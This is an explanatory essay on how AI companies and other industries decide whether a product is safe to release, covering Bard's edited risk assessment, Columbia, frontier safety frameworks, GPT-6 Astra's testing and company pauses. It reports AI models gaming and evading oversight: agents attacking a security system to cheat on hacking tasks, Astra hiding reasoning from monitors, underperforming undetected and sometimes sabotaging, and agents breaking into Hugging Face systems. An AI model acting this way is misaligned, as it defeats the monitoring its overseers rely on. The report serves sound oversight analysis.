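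The closest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who studied AI comments that all arrived during code review. Developers more often addressed short comments and those with example code. This fits the idea that people act on answers that show them what to do. But the study did not randomize the wording, and the short comments may have been about easier problems.

A large software company could run the experiment fairly cheaply by randomly presenting each moderate-severity security finding as a refusal, a condition with a suggested fix, or a risk for a manager to accept. Every team would receive its findings at the same point before release. The company could then compare fix rates, delays and the number of exemption requests. It would also have to check later for vulnerabilities, because releases might be fastest in the third group simply because managers sign off on the risks.

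### Bard and the edited risk assessment

Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Senior leaders had declared a "code red" the previous December, according to *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Insurance Journal. Employees told Bloomberg that the leaders thought the public might forgive a product's shortcomings if Google called the product an experiment.

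Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, met with the responsible innovation group, whose reviewers applied the company's AI principles. She suggested that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Google scored products for readiness in several categories, and Bloomberg reported that child safety would still require a perfect score, while 80% or 85% might be enough for fairness. If so, Google had set release conditions in advance, but its leaders could relax them when a competitor got ahead.

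In March, two reviewers who worked under Gennai recommended blocking Bard's release because they were concerned that it produced false or dangerous statements, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Business Insider (2023). The *Times*'s sources said that Gennai removed the recommendation from the risk assessment and played down the risks.

Gennai disputed this account, telling the *Times* that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. Gennai also claimed to have corrected inaccurate assumptions in the document and added further risks. In a statement reported in InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a "Pathological Liar"*, Gennai said that senior leaders in several groups had made the decision to launch. A Google spokesperson said the company was continuing to invest in the teams that apply its AI principles.

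Much of this dispute is about the form the reviewers' answer should have taken. They gave a verdict, while Gennai thought their job was to describe the risks so that others could decide. Either arrangement would have been reasonable, but Google should have chosen one before the review started. The reviewers submitted their assessment in the month of the launch, when a refusal would have been very hard to accept.

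It is unclear whether the edits made the risks look smaller, and only comparing the two versions would settle the question. Gennai could have added risks to the list and also softened the description of the worst ones, so both accounts may be partly true.

Either way, it was a mistake to let the reviewers' manager edit their assessment before it reached the people making the decision. Senior leaders can't properly accept a risk if they see only a revised account of it. Gennai could have sent them the original with a note explaining any disagreement. Because a group of leaders made the decision, no single executive had clearly accepted the risk.

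### GPT-4 Turbo and the joint safety board

Another dispute was over whether a model needed review at all. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models before release. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described the dispute in a video deposition shown in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that Murati testified that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, Murati answered "no", as Harrison Dupré (2026) also reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.

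In 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported what appears to be the same dispute. It named the model as GPT-4 Turbo and said that OpenAI's top lawyer denied giving this advice. But the article seems to have relied on documents that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had compiled largely from Murati's material, so it and the testimony may come from the same source.

OpenAI argued that Musk's lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor to his own AI company (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). That is a reason to be cautious about Musk's motives, but it doesn't address Murati's specific claim. The jury rejected the suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's move away from its original nonprofit structure, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman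 told Murati.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that in winter 2022 Altman had told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the joint board had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without its approval. Microsoft told *The New York Times* in 2024 that these tests had not used GPT-4, but later acknowledged that some had included an early version.

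A safety board's power to refuse a release is of little use if a team can skip the review, so whoever decides which releases need review can matter as much as the reviewers. If Murati's account is right, a spoken claim about legal advice was nearly enough to exempt a major model. Murati was senior enough to question it, but a junior engineer who heard the same thing from the chief executive might have gone ahead without the review.

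OpenAI could have prevented the confusion by requiring the lawyers to put any exemption in writing and send it to the safety board. DORA found that teams with a clearly understood approval process tend to deliver faster, which suggests that this rule need not slow releases down.

Fortune (2024) reported in September that Altman was leaving OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which would become independent and gain the power to delay launches. Until then, it could only make recommendations. The committee still depends on the company to tell it about a launch in time.

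### Inside the team or outside it

A reviewer who works inside a product team hears about a design early and knows whom to ask about it, but shares the team's deadline and may need its manager's support for a promotion. A separate reviewer can refuse more freely, but often sees the product late and understands less of it.

The Columbia investigation provides the best case for separation. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a presidential commission told NASA to create an independent safety office with direct authority. NASA created the office, but much of the safety work still depended on other programmes for money. Reviews in 1990, 1999 and 2002 again found that NASA's safety staff were not independent enough.

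By 2003, the shuttle programme was buying safety services from NASA's centres, so the programme's budget affected how much checking it got. One official held safety roles for the programme, the Johnson Space Center and NASA headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that safety staff could either rubber-stamp the programme's decisions or argue against people who almost always had more information.

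Engineers learned of the foam strike on Columbia's last flight on the second day of a 16-day mission, so late discovery was not the main problem. They asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The investigators argued that managers should instead have had to show that the shuttle was safe. It is uncertain whether NASA could have saved the crew, but its managers gave up the chance to find out how serious the damage was.

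A 2002 task force suggested giving an independent safety organisation one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch, which would have added a verdict at the end of the process. The Columbia investigators went further and recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority to be responsible for technical requirements, and all waivers to them, throughout the shuttle's life. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, explained that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins", as Warwick reported.

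The investigators supported this proposal with examples of organisations that already separated safety decisions from budgets and schedules. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation independently checks rockets for the US Air Force, and 2.9% of the launches it verified had failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches.

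These comparisons are encouraging but weak. The investigators chose organisations with good records, and those organisations also had strict training, experienced staff and plenty of money. The commercial rockets may have been newer or less proven designs. NASA's history is more persuasive, because outside reviewers repeatedly warned about the same lack of independence and NASA didn't fix it. That history shows that safety staff who lack independence can fail badly, but it doesn't show that independent staff would have caught the danger from foam.

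The Aerospace Corporation is also an example of how a separate reviewer can start early. Its staff begin work when the Air Force is setting the design requirements and continue until after the flight. They are independent because of who pays them and whom they answer to, so they can work closely with the engineers without needing the launch to go ahead. This arrangement is expensive. The corporation had about 2,200 technical staff, and most software companies could not afford anything similar.

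A cheaper version would seat reviewers with the product team but have someone outside it set their pay, decide their promotions and hear their objections. Embedded evaluators, the outside assessors who work inside an AI company, attempt a similar combination. Reviewers would still form friendships with the team, so a company might also rotate them between teams. Rotation could also keep them familiar with day-to-day operations, which is why the Navy's programme regularly moves key headquarters staff into the field.

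The Columbia recommendation conflicts with the argument for letting a product executive accept risks. An executive who answers for both delays and accidents may weigh them sensibly when the company would bear most of the harm from a mistake, as it might if paying customers lost service for a few hours. When most of the harm would fall on people outside the decision, such as astronauts or the public, the executive can gain from a launch without bearing much of the risk. In those cases, an independent authority should have the final say on exceptions and be involved from the design stage.

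## How AI developers turn test results into a release decision

AI developers, like NASA's shuttle programme, employ most of the people who judge whether their launches are safe. Their safety frameworks set out who tests a model, who advises on the results and who decides whether to release it. The frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company has to strengthen its safeguards or stop. Developers set these thresholds, like error budgets, before a product is ready for release. Error budgets are measured against real failures, but developers have to use tests to judge whether a model has reached a threshold.

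### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or suffer serious injuries, or that the economy loses at least hundreds of billions of dollars. Version 2 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI applied it to the model it released in September 2026. It sets two thresholds in each of three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
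|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | The model gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known weapon | It helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or does all the technical work without people |
| Cybersecurity | It automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
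| AI self-improvement | It helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer | It fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

If a model reaches High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk before deployment, for instance by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring how people use it. A model that reaches High in self-improvement requires only tighter security. At Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified adequate ones.

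OpenAI's process applies to every frontier model it plans to release. It also applies to agents that only employees use, if they are a substantial advance, and to major changes in how people can use an existing model. The sycophantic GPT-4o update probably fell outside the process, because flattery isn't one of the three areas it covers.

OpenAI first runs automated tests on a model and puts the results in a Capabilities Report for its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, or it can ask for further evaluation, such as a laboratory study. If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI also prepares a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work and the risk that remains. The group then recommends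 release, more testing or stricter conditions.

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The company's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, chooses the group's chair and can make decisions without the group. The board of directors can reverse a decision.

The group's review is therefore advisory, and the chief executive decides whether to approve the release. This makes one person clearly responsible, but severe harm would fall mostly on the public. The Columbia investigators' reasoning implies that someone with no responsibility for the schedule should have the final say on such risks. OpenAI's board comes closest to filling this role, but it can reverse a decision only if it learns of it in time.

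Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which makes it harder for leaders to overrule the group quietly. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group decides. That could prevent another dispute like the one over GPT-4 Turbo, as long as someone tells the group about the model.

It is less clear who does the testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The framework doesn't resolve the dispute because it doesn't specify who writes the Capabilities Report.

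### What OpenAI loosened and tightened

Version 2 was stricter than its predecessor in some ways. OpenAI made self-improvement a separate area and required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour as well as malicious users. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that OpenAI had not stated how confident it must be that a safeguard works, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". This criticism is fair, because two people could read the same Safeguards Report and disagree about whether it "sufficiently minimizes" a risk, and neither could prove the other wrong from the text.

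OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, because it said persuasion didn't meet the definition of severe harm, and stopped treating nuclear weapons as a risk with its own thresholds. Some of this may have returned for legal reasons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and European rules, includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

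Under Version 2, OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The last condition limits the risk that clauses like this will start a race to the bottom, which is a common worry. If every company had the same clause, each could lower its safeguards only to just above those of the least careful company, and that company couldn't lower its own because no competitor's would be weaker. But a careless developer without such a clause could keep lowering its safeguards, and the other companies could then lower theirs to just above that level.

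### The frameworks at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections that each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 2.0, from October 2024, gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy.

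In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced the previous version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0, which it said would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July (Anthropic, 2026). It opens with recommendations for the whole industry, separate from the steps Anthropic takes itself. Those steps centre on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and on Risk Reports, with rules for when the company writes them, what they contain and how outside reviewers get access. An appendix sets out commitments that relate to competitors.

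Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy weakened its commitment to pause and increased disclosure. An unconditional promise to pause is easy to check but hard for one company to keep while others continue, and Anthropic might have had to choose between breaking it and falling behind. Risk Reports give outsiders more to examine, but they can't stop a release unless someone acts on them. The policy has also changed often, but Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with each new version, so readers can see what changed.

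Google DeepMind tests its models against thresholds it calls critical capability levels. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes levels for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind tests at regular intervals and sets an alert threshold below each critical level. If a model stays under the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next round of tests won't reach the critical level either. When a model reaches a critical level, DeepMind's 2025 framework requires a corporate governance body to judge the safety case adequate before general release.

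The alert threshold works only if it is far enough below the critical level that a model can't reach that level between tests. As an invented example, suppose the critical level is a score of 80 on some test, the alert threshold is 60, and DeepMind tests every six months. A model that scores 58 today would still be below 80 at the next test if scores rose by three points a month, but not if they rose by four. When progress speeds up, DeepMind has to test more often or lower the alert threshold.

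### GPT-6 Astra from test to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model that the company placed at the Critical level, in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on the night of 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. The next day it announced this, paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. Acting before it was sure was sensible, because the danger during development would have been the same whether or not the tests were finished.

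Further testing took until 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those vulnerabilities in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious ones made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and found and used two unreported flaws in the process. In expert-led assessments, it took over a computer through a well-protected browser when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

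The company then had to show that its safeguards were good enough, both against malicious users and against Astra acting on its own. On a set of difficult requests designed to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. An attacker can try more than once, however. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be

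1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

or 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and most users are less skilled than the people who design such tests. But the calculation shows why OpenAI couldn't rely on refusals alone. It added classifiers that look for misuse, and it initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

To check how Astra behaved on its own, OpenAI gave it extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks with a tempting way to cheat, which was to attack the surrounding security system. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The difference is impressive, but a score of zero is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests. If Astra had a 3% chance of cheating on each test, it would still complete 100 tests without cheating about 5% of the time.

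OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also contains evidence against release. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage. OpenAI argued that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to misbehave, and that Astra broke security rules less often than Sol overall. This is a reasonable argument for release, but the monitors matter most if OpenAI is wrong about how the model behaves.

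On 9 September, after the launch, OpenAI revised the card to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training and how the hacking test related to training. It also added that finding no failures in tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable. Readers would have needed this information at launch to judge the release decision.

### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

The framework required OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI halted only the work that fell short of its new security requirements, and some training continued. OpenAI could argue, consistently with the framework's text, that it had specified the safeguards by writing those requirements, so the halt could end wherever a team met them. But the framework's detailed examples of safeguards are for the High level, so outsiders had no published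 Critical standard to check Astra against.

OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, eleven days after announcing that Astra might have reached that level, it still described the update as a future step. It therefore set the conditions for its most dangerous model while developing that model, which thresholds are supposed to prevent. The conditions may still have been good. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate protections for research, internal deployment and release.

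### OpenAI's training pause

Accounts of OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 differ, partly because the company stopped several kinds of work at different times. The clearest source is OpenAI's statement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which *Path to Astra* later supplemented. The events behind the pause began when AI agents taking a hacking test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though Astra was not involved.

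| What OpenAI stopped | When | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the incident, with a limited form of code execution back fairly quickly | To contain the immediate risk |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | For two weeks after the incident | To strengthen and attack-test the research systems and extend monitoring |
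| Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | From 7 August, with many workloads still paused on 18 August | Astra might have reached Critical |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | To gather evidence from smaller runs and secure the training environment |

The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. OpenAI does not give the pause's exact start and end dates. It attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident, not to the later finding about Astra, although its August statement discusses both.

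This pause is better evidence that OpenAI is willing to stop than that its framework works, because it followed an accident and no capability threshold required it. Only the stop on 7 August came directly from a threshold. OpenAI said it needed an approach that extended beyond the current framework.

The pauses appear to have been costly. OpenAI says the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Teams also had to meet conditions before resuming, so the pauses did more than delay their work.

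One of OpenAI's new rules puts the burden of proof on the people who say it is safe to continue, as the Columbia investigators wanted. If a monitor reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule will stop some harmless work, but an unnecessary pause in a training run is usually easy to reverse.

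### Anthropic's pause before general release

Anthropic's pause was closer to the usual idea of a release gate. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei announced the pause in an essay on 30 November. Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect attempts to use a model for harm, "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models required. It also limited employees' use of one model.

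The delay gives researchers six more weeks, until about 11 January 2027. Amodei said Anthropic could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". It is too early to know whether Anthropic will wait until the classifiers are good enough or end the delay after six weeks regardless. Anthropic could make this easier to judge by publishing its standard, such as the share of harmful requests the classifiers must catch, before it announces the result.

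A faulty classifier is a relatively easy reason to delay a release, because researchers can improve it without retraining the main model and the company can expect the delay to be short. If a test showed that the model itself was deceptive, fixing it might take months of new training, and the company would face much more pressure to explain the result away.

Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will lead other companies to support a broader halt, and has suggested that a federal body could decide when a pause is warranted. Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that would also slow its competitors, but it loses sales from the delay whether or not other companies follow.

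### What a safety case adds

A threshold marks the point at which a company needs better safeguards, and a safety case is meant to explain why the safeguards it has are enough. The company starts with a claim, such as "this model can't help a novice make a biological weapon", breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with reasoning and evidence. Someone who disagrees can then point to the step that fails. In safety cases for AI, developers generally argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

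Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and companies in other dangerous industries later adopted them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) accept that AI developers can learn from this history but argue that they use the term "safety case" without following enough of the established practice, because their cases mostly concern deployment. In other industries, engineers begin the case at the start of development and keep it up to date until the product goes out of use.

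AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their success in other industries. Some argue that this record doesn't support the researchers' approach if they leave out the methods those industries use. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that only confirms a decision somebody has already made.

If a case began before training, managers might instead consider whether to remove dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, or whether a planned design would make the model's reasoning harder to read. Astra shows why the second question matters. By the time OpenAI reported in the system card that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, the remaining choices were to release it, add other controls or do more training.

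The criticism is strongest for choices like these, which a developer can make in advance and can't easily reverse, and weaker for abilities that nobody can predict from the training plan. A case written only for the deployment decision can still improve that decision. Some of the researchers that Feakins and colleagues criticise deliberately limited their work to deployment, and said that others could adapt it to decisions about training.

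Another critic, Greenblatt, argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of building a case, because arguing for a conclusion harms people's thinking. Feakins and colleagues reply that building a proper safety case includes collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Both sides seem right about different organisations, depending on when the team starts its case. If it starts early, it can still discover that its claim is false and change the design. A team that starts a week before launch has a strong reason to look only for supporting evidence.

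### The outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In a published safety case, DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm this way, and tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

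Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's safety case. They praised the company for publishing a clear argument and its tests, but they couldn't tell whether it had used the case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research. Whether the case was used matters more than any technical flaw, since even a perfect safety case can't affect a release if the decision-makers don't use it.

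They found other gaps in how the case described the organisation around the model:

- It covered "internal deployment" without saying which teams would use the model, for what, or under what oversight. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android.
- It did not define severe harm.
- It did not say what new behaviour would make the case invalid, although developers deliberately improve some of the abilities whose absence it relied on.

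The reviewers also described a risk that comes from the organisation as much as from the model. Staff who rely too much on AI may gradually let their own checks weaken, and a later, more capable model could exploit the weaker checks. Tests of the current model alone wouldn't reveal this risk.

The reviewers' main technical objection was to DeepMind's claim that a model needs exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops people from causing such harm unless they are extremely good at hiding it. The reviewers replied that the CrowdStrike update caused huge losses without any stealth. They also cited a faulty software release in 2012 at the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of mistaken orders. In each case, a single bad change had passed through the normal controls.

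The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures were accidents, so they don't show that a scheming model could cause such harm on purpose. Knight Capital's loss was also below the $1 billion the reviewers used as a financial measure of severe harm. But the CrowdStrike failure shows that ordinary oversight can miss a disastrous change, and DeepMind would need to explain why a model with access to similar systems couldn't make such a change.

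The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind apart from a clarification at the start and a chance to comment on a draft. Some of the missing information may exist inside the company, but the reviewers could not tell, and neither can a user or regulator who has only the published case.

### Scoring the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the published frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Typical criteria are whether a company states how much risk it will accept, commits to safeguards in advance, and gives internal auditors a role.

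Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve on every criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best practice from any company |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
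| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is largest for governance. This is encouraging in one respect because, although measuring some risks may require new science, companies can copy each other's arrangements for deciding who has the final say. Few had done so. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

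Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairs of measurable thresholds, so that once a model reaches a certain level of ability, its safeguards must reach a certain level of effectiveness. For example, a company could require its classifiers to block 99% of weapons requests (an invented figure) once a model passed a specified biology test. Most frameworks instead used words such as "severe" or "acceptable", and phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

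Vague wording can be honest when nobody knows the right number, but it also protects the company. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less or to word their promises less precisely.

Interpreting the low totals requires some caution because some of the researchers had also helped write the risk management proposal behind the criteria, and other experts might have chosen different criteria or weights. The researchers scored Anthropic's policy before the company rewrote it, so the 34% score doesn't describe version 3.4.

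Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on judgement, that they measure whether a commitment is present and not how good it is, and that written commitments may not match what companies do. In 2026, for example, Anthropic paused a release after replacing its original promise to pause, and OpenAI stopped training for two weeks although its framework did not require it. A company could also have an excellent framework and ignore it. To check whether a company follows its framework, an assessor would need the advisory group's dated recommendations and the decisions that followed, including any release that went ahead against the group's advice.

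## How much time testing gets before an AI model is released

Dated records of tests and decisions would also show whether a finding could still have changed a launch. Suppose a developer needs five days to test a model, two to interpret the results and seven to repair a serious fault. For the repair to be ready by launch day, the number of days between the final checkpoint and the launch has to satisfy

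*R* ≥ 5 + 2 + 7 = 14

The final checkpoint therefore has to exist at least 14 days before launch.

| Final checkpoint ready | Serious fault confirmed | Result if the repair takes seven days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days before launch | 7 days before launch | The launch goes ahead on time |
| 10 days before | 3 days before | The launch is 4 days late |
| 7 days before | On launch day | The launch is 7 days late |
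| 4 days before | 3 days after launch | Users have the faulty model for 10 days |

If testers receive the checkpoint seven days before launch, they can complete every planned test and report the results accurately, but the developer will still have to delay the launch or accept any fault they find. Sometimes the developer can switch off the affected feature instead, but many faults aren't confined to one feature.

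Even 14 days is optimistic, because a full retest of the repaired model takes another seven, for a total of 21. If training finishes a week late and the launch date doesn't move, the testers lose that week. A developer could avoid this by setting the launch date only once the final checkpoint exists, but its marketing staff and business customers would have less notice.

### Testing earlier checkpoints

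Developers can gain time by testing a checkpoint saved before training ends. If the developer in the example tests a checkpoint four weeks before launch, it has the results with three weeks left to fix problems. But those results are for an earlier version of the model than the one the public will use.

Tests on an early checkpoint predict the final model's abilities better than its behaviour. More training usually adds ability, so if an early checkpoint can help someone make a weapon, the final model probably can too, and it may be able to even if the checkpoint can't. Whether the checkpoint behaves well or badly, the final model may behave differently, because training that makes a model more helpful can also make it more willing to flatter users or help with harmful requests.

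Safeguards can also affect test scores in unexpected ways. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) mention a model that scored better with its safeguards than without them. They ask developers to name the exact version they tested and the safeguards that were active.

A reasonable compromise is to run the full tests early and repeat a small part of them on the final checkpoint. The developer could repeat the tests on which the early checkpoint came closest to a limit, plus a random sample of the others. If the results differed by more than an agreed amount, it would run the full tests again and postpone the launch.

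However, a short repeat will detect only large changes. Suppose two checkpoints each answer a separate random set of 200 questions and get about half right. Even if they are equally capable, their scores will differ by about ten percentage points or more by chance in one comparison out of 20. Using the same questions for both reduces the noise.

### From six months to a few days

In July 2024, Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski of *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its new tests for catastrophic risk into one week before launching GPT-4o that May. Three people familiar with the matter said safety staff had felt pressure to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

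OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, though it recognised the launch had been stressful for its teams. It said it had held back some of the model's audio and video features to continue its safety work. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the *Post* that a week had been enough to complete them, but that the timing had been tight and the company was rethinking its approach.

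Both accounts could be right. A week may be enough to run every planned test, but it leaves little time to investigate an odd result or fix a fault. The party is weaker evidence than it sounds, since companies have to plan events in advance and can cancel them, but it suggests that employees expected the results to support release.

The following April, Criddle reported in the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers just days to assess its latest models, down from several months. Some testers had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI planned to release soon afterwards. A person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had six months for that model and discovered some dangerous capabilities only after two months.

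OpenAI told the newspaper that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former employee objected to releasing a different version from the one testers had assessed. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints it tested were "basically identical" to the models it launched.

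Fewer days of testing don't necessarily mean less testing, because a computer can now run in hours a set of questions that people once took weeks to write and grade. But automation doesn't help much with a laboratory study of whether novices can follow a model's instructions, or with finding a capability that nobody thought to test for. The dangerous capabilities that testers found in GPT-4 after two months may have been ones that nobody had thought to test for.

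More recent evidence suggests that testing times have not simply kept shrinking. GPT-6 Astra got more than three weeks of further testing after the first sign that it might have reached the Critical level.

| Model | Reported time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Six months | Testing before launch, according to one tester |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week | Tests for catastrophic risk |
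| o3, April 2025 | Less than a week | The time that some testers had |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 26 days | Further testing after the first sign of Critical capability |

These figures don't show a reliable trend, because they cover different kinds of testing and three come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Astra probably got more time because the early results were alarming. Even then, OpenAI released it only two days after testing ended. OpenAI had been studying results throughout August, so it didn't have to interpret them all in those two days. But if the last day of testing had produced a serious surprise, it would have had to delay the launch or accept the risk.

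### What drug approvals reveal about deadlines

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI models that get less testing cause more harm. But there is data on review deadlines at the FDA, which has had target dates for drug reviews since a 1992 law allowed it to charge drug companies fees.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that the FDA's approvals clustered in the weeks before its review deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a later black-box warning, the most serious kind of warning on a drug's label. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8.

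FDA staff disputed the result in a letter to the same journal, *The New England Journal of Medicine*. They said the researchers' data contained errors, and that they found no significant link in the agency's own records. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data and stood by their conclusion. The original odds ratios are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect.

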